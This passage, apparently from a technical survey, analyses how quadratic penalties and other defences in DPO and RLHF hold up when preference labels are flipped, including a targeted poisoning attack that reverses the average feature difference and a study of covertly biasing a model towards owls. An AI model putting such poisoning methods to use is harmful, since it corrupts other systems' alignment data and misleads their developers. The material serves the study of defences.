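Π is the set of policies the model can represent, n is the number of pairs, and V_max is the largest difference between two implicit rewards. The proof assumes that

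- preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R_max;
- both answers in each pair come from the reference policy;
- Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty;
- V_max is finite;
- the developer chooses β suitably for the policy to be matched.

More data reduces the sampling term but not the √α term. The constants are also large. If R_max is 1, the shortfall can never exceed 1, and the smallest possible κ is e², or about 7.4. The corruption term alone then exceeds 1 once α is above 1.8%, so the theorem shows how the error grows with corruption but gives no useful bound at the 30% level of the SHP tests. The theorem also doesn't cover the targeted attack on SHP, because it lets an adversary choose the distributions of the false labels but assumes that the affected pairs are chosen at random.

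Square χPO has a stronger result for labels that a developer flips on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. The developer reverses each label at random with a known probability ρ, so no single recorded label reveals what a person chose. The method corrects for this by rescaling the labels by c = 1/(1 − 2ρ), and the sampling term grows by the same factor. At ρ = 0.3, c is 2.5, so matching the accuracy of unflipped labels takes about six times as many pairs, but the error still vanishes as the dataset grows. Corrupting the data before the privacy step adds √α to the error, and corrupting it afterwards adds √(cα), which is 58% more at this flip rate. Zhou and colleagues ran only proof-of-concept experiments and left a full evaluation to later work.

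### Penalties in a separate reward model

In two-stage RLHF, a developer can penalise the rewards before training the policy. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap r_w − r_l between the two answers' rewards, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the loss. A penalty of (c/2)(r_w + r_l)² removes this ambiguity by pushing the sum of the rewards towards zero. If the model can set the sum and the gap independently, the penalty doesn't affect the gap, so it neither biases the learned preferences nor protects against flipped labels.

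A penalty on the size of each reward does both. Since

r_w² + r_l² = ½(r_w + r_l)² + ½(r_w − r_l)²,

the penalty (c/2)(r_w² + r_l²) contains a penalty on the gap, to which it adds a curvature of c/2. With c = 0.01 and unanimous labels, the gap settles at about 3.9 instead of growing without limit. If 30% of the labels on the same comparison are flipped, it settles at 0.83, almost the same as the 0.85 it would reach with no penalty. A small penalty on rewards therefore stops the model from becoming overconfident about pairs with few labels, but barely restrains a consistent error in many labels.

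Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF can be more robust than DPO in practice partly because developers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits unanimous labels, which keeps the resulting policy closer to the reference. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection. A stronger reward penalty that shrinks every reward gap by the same factor would add little, because a larger β during policy training has the same effect.

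### The objection to uniform regularisation

A reference model is usually good on some prompts and poor on others, and training should ideally preserve the good answers and change the poor ones. Hu, He and Wipf prove that a broad family of losses can't do this. The family includes every loss that depends on a difference between increasing functions of the two probability ratios and, as that difference grows, never falls again once it has risen. The DPO, IPO and χPO losses all have this form. Under mild conditions on the labels, if such a loss brings the policy closer to people's preferences where the reference is poor, it must move the policy away from them where the reference was already right.

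This is because these losses measure progress from the reference. Suppose two prompts each have two possible answers, and people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. The reference produces that answer 80% of the time on one prompt and 20% on the other. DPO with β = 1 multiplies the odds by 4 in both cases, which improves the second prompt from 20% to 50% but pushes the first from 80% to 94%, past the rate people prefer.

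Adding a penalty that halves both shifts in log-odds gives 33% on the poor prompt and 89% on the good one. This corrects some of DPO's overshoot where the reference was right, but also undoes some of the improvement where the reference was wrong. The theorem does not cover the parameter penalty, but the same objection applies, because that penalty's pull grows with distance from the reference and so is strongest where the policy needs to move furthest.

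Hu, He and Wipf propose a loss called TYPO that avoids the problem. Its preference term, log(1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)), doesn't contain the reference, and a separate term penalises KL divergence from the reference with weight λ. On the good prompt, both terms have their minimum at 80%, so the policy stays there at any λ. On the poor prompt, λ = 0.5 gives 60%. A uniform penalty can therefore preserve good behaviour if the preference term has its own minimum at the right policy. In a small test with one good and one poor prompt, TYPO improved the policy on the poor prompt without making it worse on the good one, while DPO, IPO and a variant of DPO with a different divergence each failed to do both.

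This reply depends on correct labels. If flipped labels make the answers on the good prompt look equally popular, TYPO with λ = 0.5 lowers the first answer's probability from 80% to 60%. A penalty that relaxed wherever the reference seemed poor would be riskier still, because the labels are often the main evidence that the reference is poor, and an adversary could flip them to remove the penalty. Penalising every prompt alike reduces accuracy, but it prevents an adversary from switching the penalty off.

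### What each choice suits

| Quadratic term | Curvature | Main bias | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, centred on θ_ref | λ in every direction | Weakens thinly covered preferences most | Consistent flips in thinly covered directions, with a trusted reference |
| Parameters, centred on zero | λ in every direction | Also erodes earlier learning | Parameters that start at zero |
| Margins (IPO) | Constant in the margin, none without coverage | Same target for every pair | Unanimous or single labels, random flips |
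| Probability ratios (χPO) | Constant in the ratio, but not in the training loss | Keeps rare answers rare | Poor coverage, long training |
| Probability errors (Square χPO) | Negative at very low margins | As χPO | Private labels, low rates of random corruption |
| Reward size | c/2 in each reward gap | Shrinks large gaps most | Two-stage RLHF with few labels per pair |

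## Testing the penalty on data with flipped labels

In theory, the penalty adds error when wrong labels only weaken what the policy learns, and reduces it when they push the policy past the reference. Yang and colleagues tested both situations on SHP, training plain DPO and regularised DPO on the same labels.

### The set-up

The researchers drew 200,000 pairs from SHP and used 160,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. Every run trained a log-linear policy on the 384 frozen features, starting from the same reference policy. Regularised DPO differed from plain DPO only by adding the penalty, with λ = 0.001.

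The experiment compared untouched labels with three kinds of 30% label flips: random flips, flips on the most influential pairs, and targeted flips. The random-flip scores are averages over ten sets of flips, while the other two attacks each used one fixed set.

To measure candidate-set KL, Yang and colleagues paired each of 5,000 test prompts with a list of 100 answers, made up of the prompt's own two and 98 drawn from the training data.

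Yang and colleagues trained the reference policy on the same 160,000 SHP pairs. They must have used the original labels, because they needed the reference policy to construct the targeted attack. The penalty therefore pulled the policy towards a model that wrong labels had not affected. Some developers won't have such a model. If they fine-tuned their starting model on the preferred answers in a tampered dataset, the penalty pulls the policy towards a model that has already learned from some of the wrong labels.

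### Why the penalty hurt twice and helped twice

| Labels | DPO | Regularised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 0.069 |
| 30% flipped at random | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| 30% flipped, most influential pairs | 0.155 | 0.109 |
| 30% flipped, targeted | 0.289 | 0.130 |

The metric compares every other policy with plain DPO trained on untouched labels, so plain DPO scores zero on those labels by definition. The penalised policy's score of 0.069 on the same labels is therefore entirely regularisation bias.

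On clean labels, plain DPO moved about 20 from the reference, whereas regularised DPO moved at most about 3.2, assuming the reference's own training started at zero. This limit follows from how the researchers trained the reference. They used a logistic loss plus a quadratic penalty of 0.001 centred on zero. Regularised DPO on clean labels has exactly the same loss when written in terms of θ − θ_ref, so its solution is as far from the reference as the minimum of the reference's loss is from zero. After 5,000 steps, the reference parameters had length 2.26. The penalty alone guarantees that 5,000 steps from zero cover at least 71% of the distance to the minimum, so the minimum is at most about 3.2 from zero.

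Random flips leave only about 40% of the average feature difference, so plain DPO stops short of θ*, and the penalty makes the policy move even less. The penalty made the policy less sensitive to the flips, which raised the score by 0.041 without the penalty and by 0.018 with it. But the penalty also added 0.069 of bias, more than the 0.041 that the flips added under plain DPO.

The most influential pairs contribute more than their share to that average, so flipping their labels can reverse it in some directions even though 70% of the labels are still correct. Plain DPO ended at a distance of 25.2 from the clean solution, farther than it started. The penalty limited this movement and reduced the score by 30%.

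The targeted attack aimed at the mirror image of θ* across the reference. At θ*, the pairs' pushes (1 − σ(z_i))v_i add up to zero. At the mirror image, every margin changes sign, so the pushes become σ(z_i)v_i and add up to the sum of all the v_i. To cancel that sum, the adversary must flip pairs whose v_i add up to the same total, which exactly reverses the average feature difference. Since labels affect the log-linear loss only through this average, a perfect attack would have the same effect as reversing all 160,000 labels. The actual attack flipped 48,000 labels and left 9.4% of the sum uncancelled, so it came close to this effect.

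Plain DPO followed the reversed labels a long way. Regularised DPO also moved in the wrong direction, but probably only about as far as it moves in the right direction on clean labels. This cut the score by 55%.

### The missing baseline

Yang and colleagues don't report how the untrained reference model scores, so their results can't directly show whether regularised training on attacked data was better than no preference training.

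Their parameter distances suggest it wasn't. Under targeted flips, the two methods that combined the penalty with trimming or downweighting ended 21.2 and 21.5 from θ*, slightly farther than the reference, which is about 20.15 away (half of 40.3). But the paper doesn't give this distance for the penalty alone, and parameter distance is a poor guide to policy distance, so the comparison also needs the reference's candidate-set KL.

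It is possible to estimate that score from the published ones. Three of the regularised policies should lie close to a straight line through the reference. If the clean-label policy is at position 1 and the reference at 0, the random-flip policy is at about 0.4 and the targeted-flip policy at about −1. For log-linear policies, KL from a fixed policy is a convex function of the parameters, so its graph along this line can bend only upwards. This limits the reference's score from both sides:

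- The reference is midway between the clean-label and targeted-flip policies, so its score is at most their average, (0.069 + 0.130)/2, or about 0.10.
- Moving from position 1 to 0.4 raises the score by 0.018. Over the remaining 0.4 it must rise at least as steeply, which adds at least 0.012 to 0.087 and again gives about 0.10.

The positions are approximate, because the attack didn't reverse the average perfectly and the 40% figure is exact only for small margins. Still, the estimate is supported by results from WDPO, another tested loss that penalises squared distance from the reference. Its penalty starts at about ten times the strength used here, so the trained model should stay close to the reference. WDPO scored between 0.096 and 0.103 on all four sets of labels.

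If the reference policy scores about 0.10, regularised DPO improved on it when labels were untouched (0.069) or flipped at random (0.087). Training with targeted flips (0.130), and probably with flips on the most influential pairs (0.109), left the policy farther from clean DPO than it had started. The penalty more than halved the damage from the targeted attack, but skipping preference training would have avoided that damage.

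The estimate also makes the penalty look more harmful on clean data, where regularised DPO closed only about 30% of the gap between the reference model and plain DPO. Much of its apparent robustness came from learning little from any labels, right or wrong.

### How many targeted flips it takes for the penalty to help

Yang and colleagues also varied the attack budget on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They trained on 6,000 pairs from each dataset with three random seeds, again with λ = 0.001. Training started from a reference that gives all answers equal probability. All the label flips were targeted. The scores are KL divergences over only two candidates, the preferred and rejected answers, so they aren't comparable with the 100-answer scores.

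Each cell gives the score for plain DPO first and regularised DPO second. The crossover, where the two score equally, is estimated by linear interpolation between the published averages.

| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.076 / 0.040 | 0.110 / 0.043 | just under 10% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 / 0.023 | 0.024 / 0.027 | 0.049 / 0.030 | 0.071 / 0.032 | about 11% |
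| HH-RLHF | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.083 / 0.065 | 0.120 / 0.072 | about 14% |

With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty at least doubled the score on all three datasets. At 20% and 30%, it helped on all three, though much less on HH-RLHF than on the other two. At 10%, it made almost no difference on SHP and hurt on the other two.

The crossovers are near 10% because the attack is almost exactly halfway to its target at that budget. The adversary needs flipped pairs whose feature differences add up to the sum over the whole dataset, and at 10% it had 48% to 52% of that sum left to cancel. At the halfway point, the average feature difference is close to zero, so on balance the labels don't push the policy in either direction. With fewer flips they still push it towards the right answers, but more weakly, and with more flips they push it towards the wrong ones. On HH-RLHF the penalty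 began to help only at a larger budget, perhaps because the flips reversed some preferences well before others.

Changing λ would probably not move these crossovers much, because in a single direction the flips alone determine whether pulling the policy back towards the reference helps or hurts. A smaller λ reduces both the harm and the benefit.

The crossovers apply only to targeted flips. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random in the main experiment, the penalty still doubled the distance from clean DPO. A developer who knows only that 15% of the labels are wrong therefore can't tell whether the penalty will help.

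### A small neural policy

The theory doesn't cover neural networks, so Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test on one. They compressed the frozen SHP features to 32 numbers and passed them through a layer of eight hidden units, which gives 272 trained parameters. They trained it on 6,000 pairs with three seeds, starting from a randomly initialised network that also served as the reference. To define the attack's target, they trained the same network with every label reversed.

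With 30% targeted flips, candidate-set KL was 0.213 for plain DPO and 0.141 for regularised DPO. This 34% reduction is smaller than the 55% in the main experiment, but results varied across seeds by only about 0.02 around each average, so the benefit is probably real. With 5% flips, the penalty again made the result worse.

This shows that the pattern can hold when the policy is not log-linear. But the features here were frozen, whereas a language model's features change during training, and a test with 272 parameters is weak evidence of how a penalty behaves with billions. The random reference also differs from a real starting model, which can already write sensible answers.

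### What closeness to clean DPO leaves out

None of these scores measures whether the answers are good. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how far closeness and quality can differ. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They then used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

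Plain DPO's win rate fell to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. But a method that reduces the weight of suspicious pairs won 55.1% with 30% flipped, so a policy trained on corrupted labels beat one trained on the original labels. Candidate-set KL treats every departure from clean DPO as an error, including improvements like this one.

Clean DPO may be an especially poor standard on SHP. The reference model had already learned from the labels before DPO trained the policy on them again, so the preferences in θ* are probably stronger than the labels support. A policy that stops short of θ* could predict people's choices better.

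The candidate lists have weaknesses too. Almost all of the 98 added answers were written for other prompts, so the score depends heavily on how a policy ranks irrelevant text. A real attack may instead depend on how the policy chooses between two plausible answers, one of them harmful. Some prompts probably contribute nothing because they fill the encoder's 256 tokens, leaving all 100 candidates with the same features. This may affect about a fifth of the test prompts, judging by the share of training pairs with identical features. These prompts lower all the scores but don't change their order.

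### Evidence from full language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a full language model on flipped preference labels with a quadratic penalty on its parameters. The related experiments each cover part of this setup.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) come closest to this test in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, by repeatedly sampling several answers, selecting the one that a reward model scored highest and fine-tuning on it. To try to preserve skills such as translation and reading comprehension, they added an L2 penalty on the distance from the starting weights. The penalty preserved more of those skills but lowered the reward, so its drawback also appears in a full model. The experiment had no flipped labels, so it doesn't test whether the penalty protects against them.

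Varying the penalty's strength in ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives similar results. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), plain fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.780 on held-out questions and 0.946 on new facts. Elastic weight consolidation, a quadratic penalty that restrains important weights more than others, raised held-out accuracy to 0.826 at its best-balanced strength without reducing accuracy on new facts. A much stronger setting raised held-out accuracy to 0.869, but accuracy on new facts fell to 0.444.

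*From Weights to Features* (2026) offers an explanation from experiments in which a model learns one task after another. Protecting the weights that matter for an old task restricts learning on the next task almost as much, so a λ large enough to prevent forgetting also suppresses learning. The penalty may have the same difficulty separating correct labels from flipped ones, since both change the same weights.

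The closest evidence on random noise comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), where strengthening KL regularisation by raising β did not offset noisy preferences and sometimes made the results worse. A larger β is not equivalent to a quadratic penalty, but the result resembles the random-flip result on SHP.

### A test procedure

A developer can test the penalty on a modest set of pairs whose labels people have checked, and then flip some of them deliberately. The basic test has five parts:

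1. Train plain DPO on the checked labels.
2. Train regularised DPO on the same labels. The difference from the first run is the cost of the penalty.
3. Flip some labels and train plain DPO on the result.
4. Train regularised DPO on exactly the same flipped labels. The difference from the third run is the protection.
5. Score the untrained reference with every measure used for the other policies.

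The four training runs should share a starting model, data order and number of steps. The number of steps matters because plain DPO can keep changing the model long after the penalised run has converged, which makes the penalty look more protective in longer runs.

If the penalty is part of a larger defence, the developer should also test the penalty alone. Under targeted flips on SHP, trimming and the penalty together reduced the score from 0.289 to 0.118. The penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, which is most of the improvement.

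Averaging the weights of the plain DPO policy with those of the reference is another useful control, and it needs no extra training. It shortens the update by the same factor in every direction. Lin and colleagues found that it gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skills than nearly all the other methods they tried. On SHP, with the reference at about 0.10, convexity implies that a policy that kept 15% of the attacked update would score at most 0.128, about the same as the penalty. The published results therefore don't show that the penalty protects against this attack better than averaging does.

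Flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% are enough to show roughly where a crossover lies. The test should use random flips and at least one directed pattern at each rate, such as reversing the labels on a single topic. Yang and colleagues chose their flips to attack plain DPO, and with λ = 0.001 their target was too far from the reference for regularised DPO to reach. The test should therefore also include an adversary who knows about the penalty and can aim for a closer target.

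The sweep over penalty strengths λ should run from a value that barely changes the policy trained on clean labels to one that holds that policy at the reference, with each value three to ten times the previous one. Recording ‖θ − θ_ref‖ for each run shows whether the penalty had any effect, which it may not at the small learning rates common in language-model training.

The main measure of quality should be how often people, or a judge not trained on the suspect labels, prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses this comparison with 1,000 prompts. Even with 2,000 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate near 50% by about two percentage points either way. Results also vary between training seeds, so confirming a small gain requires several seeds.

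Tests of a directed attack should also measure how often the model shows the promoted behaviour before and after training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on preference data that covertly encourages a model to write about owls, and reports that owls appear in 0.5% of the untrained model's stories. Without this baseline, a reader couldn't tell how much of the later owl content came from training. Rare topics should also be scored separately, because they barely affect an average over prompts.

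The table lists the main ways the penalty can fail and how each appears in the results.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Worse than plain DPO on both checked and flipped labels | The flips only weaken the correct preferences, and the penalty weakens them further |
| Better than plain DPO on flipped labels, but worse than the reference | The flips reversed some preferences, and the penalty only limited the damage |
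| Nearly the same score at every flip rate, close to the reference's | λ is so strong that the policy learns little from any labels |
| Same scores and same distance from the reference as plain DPO | λ is too weak, or training is too short for it to act |
| Closer to clean DPO, but no higher win rate | Clean DPO is a poor standard for these data |
| Good average win rate, but poor answers on rare topics | The penalty has removed preferences that few pairs support |
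| Protection against fixed flips, but not against an informed adversary | The original attack was aimed at plain DPO |

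## Combining the penalty with other defences, or replacing it

The quadratic penalty restrains every preference, whether or not anyone has tampered with the labels behind it. Other defences remove suspect pairs, correct for an assumed error rate, or change how much each pair counts. Some work well with the penalty, but for several kinds of noise they work better without it.

### Trimming influential pairs

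In log-linear DPO, flipping the label of pair i changes that pair's gradient by a fixed vector of length β‖v_i‖. Yang and colleagues use this length as a score. A defender can compute it from a tampered dataset before training, because it doesn't depend on which answer the label favours. The score measures how much harm a flip could do, not the probability that someone flipped the pair.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Let δ be the highest score left and S_K the sum of the removed scores. If the attacker's K flips all survive the trimming, they shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Removing pairs also changes the gradient when every label is correct, by an amount B that is at most (Kδ + S_K)/N. With the penalty added, the stability bound becomes

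(B + λR + Kδ/(N − K)) / (μ_G + λ),

where μ_G is the curvature that the retained pairs supply. Trimming is meant to lower the numerator by limiting what the surviving flips can do, while the penalty raises the denominator.

Trimming never improves a bound calculated from the scores alone, because the limit on B already includes all of S_K/N, the most that K flips can shift the average gradient without trimming. Trimming helps only if the removed pairs have about the same average clean gradient as the rest, which makes the true B small. An attacker who knows the rule can also flip pairs that score just below the cutoff. When K is 30% of the data, the limit on surviving flips is lower than S_K/N only if the removed scores average more than 1.43 times δ.

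Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked r among the top K a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ).

The method approaches hard trimming when τ is small and plain DPO when τ is large. With the SHP settings, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the most influential pair has a weight of 0.09 and the pair at the cutoff has a weight of almost 1. Together, the 48,000 most influential pairs keep 38% of their total weight.

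The table gives candidate-set KL on SHP with 30% of labels flipped.

| Defence | Random flips | Most influential pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K and penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

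When the flips fall on the most influential pairs, Trim-K removes every wrong label. Its score of 0.018 comes entirely from discarding 48,000 pairs, since Trim-K scores the same on untouched labels with the same K. Adding the penalty raises the score to 0.080, because no wrong labels remain for it to counteract.

Targeted flips are harder to remove. Because the attack doesn't pick pairs by length alone, Trim-K removed only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs and discarded 27,768 correctly labelled ones. The share of flipped labels fell from 30% to 25%, yet the policy ended farther from clean DPO than it did with no defence. The retained labels probably still pushed the policy in the wrong direction overall. The retained pairs also have shorter feature differences, so the parameters have to move farther to produce the same margins.

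### How much trimming adds to the penalty

Under targeted flips, trimming lowered the penalised score by 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. To check whether the scores mattered, Yang and colleagues also removed 48,000 pairs at random, keeping the pairs whose answers have identical features. Removal by score did better in all ten trials, by an average of 0.009 under targeted flips and 0.028 when the flips fell on the most influential pairs. Random removal did better by 0.004 under random flips and by 0.009 on untouched labels, where discarding the influential pairs loses more information. Shuffling the Soft-Trim-K weights among pairs gave the same pattern, with differences about half as large.

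These controls don't establish why trimming helps against targeted flips. Trimming removes the pairs with the longest feature differences, which contribute the most curvature, so the same λ holds the policy closer to the reference. If the reference scores about 0.10, as the published results suggest, moving closer to it would lower the score under targeted flips and raise it under random flips. Trimming had both effects. Random removal doesn't favour flipped pairs over other informative ones, yet it also lowered the score under targeted flips slightly, to about 0.127. It increased the share of pairs with identical features from 22% to 31%, which weakens the data relative to the penalty. A run on the full dataset with a somewhat larger λ would show how much of the gain comes from staying closer to the reference. That can't explain the score of 0.080 under influential flips, which is better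 than the reference's estimated score.

On the three smaller datasets, adding trimming to the penalty changed the average score by at most 0.004 at any attack budget. Trimming helped the small neural policy more, lowering its penalised score from 0.141 to 0.115 with 30% targeted flips. Recomputing the pairs' scores every 500 steps lowered it further, to 0.106. Trimming without the penalty again did worse than plain DPO, scoring 0.297 against 0.213.

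A defender also has to guess K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defender discards or downweights more good data than necessary. On untouched SHP labels, wrongly assuming 48,000 flips worsened the result by 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K.

Yang and colleagues then fixed a targeted attack at 20% of 6,000 pairs and varied the assumed K from zero to 32%. The scores compare only two answers per prompt. On HH-RLHF, Trim-K's score rose from 0.082 at K = 0 to 0.110 at K = 32% without the penalty, but stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 with it. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. The researchers also chose K by measuring closeness to the clean policy on held-out pairs, which a real defender couldn't do. This procedure chose K = 0 in eight of nine runs of Trim-K without the penalty. Against this attack, trimming is worth using only with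 the penalty, and the exact K matters little.

### Correcting the loss for random flips

Label smoothing trains on each pair as though its label had a probability ε of being wrong. The loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z), and since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, this equals

ℓ(z) + εz.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing biases the loss. They propose a corrected version whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true labels:

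[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

In a log-linear policy, the terms added by smoothing and by the corrected loss are both linear in θ, so neither adds curvature. They only rescale the average feature difference v̄, which carries all the information in the labels. Smoothing multiplies v̄ by 1 − 2ε, and the corrected loss divides it by 1 − 2ε. Random flips at rate ε already multiply v̄ by 1 − 2ε on average, so the corrected loss cancels their average effect, while smoothing shrinks v̄ again.

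If clean labels favour an answer with some feature 90% of the time, randomly flipping 30% of them lowers this to 66%. Plain DPO learns a preference of 66%, smoothing with ε = 0.3 learns 56%, and the corrected loss recovers 90%.

On SHP with 30% random flips, the corrected loss scored 0.010, the best result of any method and about a quarter of plain DPO's 0.041. It used the true flip rate, which a developer would have to estimate. The correction also magnifies chance variation. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), the same factor that Square χPO incurs when correcting private labels.

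The same correction increases the damage from targeted flips. It assumes that the flips have weakened v̄, but the attack has reversed it, so dividing by 0.4 makes the reversed signal 2.5 times as strong. If an adversary has lowered agreement from 90% to 20%, the corrected target is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.4, or −25%. No probability can be negative, so the loss has no minimum and the policy keeps moving towards the worse answer. On SHP, the corrected loss scored 1.079 under targeted flips, against 0.289 for plain DPO, and its parameters ended at a distance of more than 50 from θ*. It also did worse than plain DPO when the flips fell on the most influential pairs, scoring 0.304 against 0.155.

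Results from full language models agree with the theory for random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from preferences with 40% of labels flipped at random. The average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. On HH-RLHF with its original labels, an assumed flip rate of 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing.

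Smoothing affects curvature indirectly. When every label on a comparison agrees, smoothing with ε = 0.1 keeps the margin from growing without limit and stops it at 2.2, where the logistic factor is still 0.09. The corrected loss does the opposite and keeps increasing the margin on pairs the policy already fits. Adding the quadratic penalty would guarantee a minimum, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

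### Giving less weight to pairs that fit badly

The corrected loss needs a flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid this by letting the policy judge the labels as it trains. Their method, DR-DPO, minimises

−β′ log(average of exp(−ℓ_i/β′)),

which weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓ_i/β′). At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to σ(z_i), the probability the policy gives to the label. A flipped pair with a margin of −2 therefore pushes only as hard as the correct pair with a margin of 2, not seven times as hard as in plain DPO.

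DR-DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually trains against the worst dataset within some distance of the observed one. DR-DPO instead trains on a favourable dataset, because it gives more weight to the pairs the model already fits.

This reweighting removes curvature. At the reference policy, with β = 1, the Hessian of the DR-DPO loss is

(1 − 1/β′) · Σ/4 + v̄v̄ᵀ/(4β′),

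where Σ is the feature covariance. Plain DPO has Σ/4. At β′ = 1, the only curvature left is along v̄, so the loss offers no resistance at first in any perpendicular direction.

DR-DPO therefore strengthens whichever preference most labels support. When all pairs differ in the same single feature, it multiplies the learned log-odds by β′/(β′ − 1), and at β′ = 1 it drives any majority preference towards certainty. This amplification can offset random flips, which weaken a majority without reversing it, but it also strengthens a false majority created by an attack. Under targeted flips on SHP, DR-DPO scored 1.066, almost as bad as the corrected loss. Surprisingly, it scored close to zero on untouched labels, although the formula implies that it should exaggerate preferences there as well.

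Two experiments with randomly flipped labels seem to conflict. On SHP, DR-DPO's candidate-set KL from the clean policy was 0.082, twice that of plain DPO. But Wu and colleagues found that DR-DPO beat DPO when they trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. It ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, against 55.2% for DPO, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, against 49.0%. Both results can be right, because exaggerating a correct preference raises candidate-set KL but doesn't lower ranking accuracy, and a judge may even favour the stronger policy. However, DR-DPO's win rate was lower, at 56.7%, with no added flips, so factors other than label quality must also affect the GPT-4 comparison.

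### Training for the worst case

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) train against unfavourable datasets in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They do this because users may have different preferences from the annotators, not because labels are wrong.

The WDPO method of Xu and colleagues considers datasets whose inputs have moved slightly. In practice, it adds a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to its inputs. For a log-linear policy, this sensitivity is proportional to ‖θ − θ_ref‖, so the penalty pulls the parameters towards the reference. They penalise the root mean square of the sensitivity. Yang and colleagues leave out the square root, so their penalty starts out close to a strong quadratic one. It weakens as the policy fits the labels.

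KLDPO, from the same paper, weights each pair by exp((ℓ_i − average loss)/τ), so the pairs that fit worst count most. This is the reverse of DR-DPO's weighting and has the opposite effect on curvature. At the reference, it multiplies the data's curvature by 1 + 1/τ in directions perpendicular to v̄, which is a factor of 21 at the τ of 0.05 used in the SHP tests. When all pairs differ in one feature, it also divides the learned log-odds by 21. If 90% of labels favour the better answer, the policy then chooses that answer 52.6% of the time, and an attack that lowers the share of such labels to 20% reduces this to 48.4%.

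| Labels | Corrected loss | DR-DPO | WDPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | about 0 | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| 30% flipped at random | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.096 |
| 30% flipped, most influential pairs | 0.304 | 0.423 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| 30% flipped, targeted | 1.079 | 1.066 | 0.103 | 0.107 |

The scores of WDPO and KLDPO barely vary across the four sets of labels, and WDPO scores lowest of the tested methods under targeted flips. This is probably because both stay near the reference. If the reference scores about 0.10, then on untouched labels WDPO closed about 4% of the gap between the reference and clean DPO, and KLDPO about 11%. Both might do better with weaker settings, but Yang and colleagues report only one setting for each.

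These scores don't show that the methods fail at their intended task, because Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferences from a reward model and then tested it on other skills. KLDPO scored higher than DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). These comparisons are with DPO, not the starting model, so the gains may again come from preserving what the model could already do. Xu and colleagues' bound on the parameter error also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO.

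### When the error rate depends on the pair

A single flip rate is often unrealistic, because annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Suppose labels are wrong 5% of the time on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Correcting all labels for the average rate of 20% leaves the signal 50% too strong on easy pairs and 50% too weak on hard ones.

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, which uses features such as length to estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The paper tests the method by assigning flip probabilities with a randomly initialised logistic model and flipping the pairs whose probability exceeds a threshold. It limits FA-DPO's flip model to length-based features to imitate the mismatch between an estimated error model and the real causes of error.

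With Pythia-1B, FA-DPO performed well on UltraFeedback despite the flipped labels. As the rate of added flips rose from 0 to 40%, one of the two reported scores fell from 73.1 to 70.8 and the other rose from 66.9 to 69.8. On HH_Golden, one score fell only from 99.6 to 98.8, but the other fell from 88.7 to 78.6. These flips follow a pattern detectable from the pair's features. But a targeted attacker chooses pairs for their effect on the policy, so length may be little help in finding the wrong labels.

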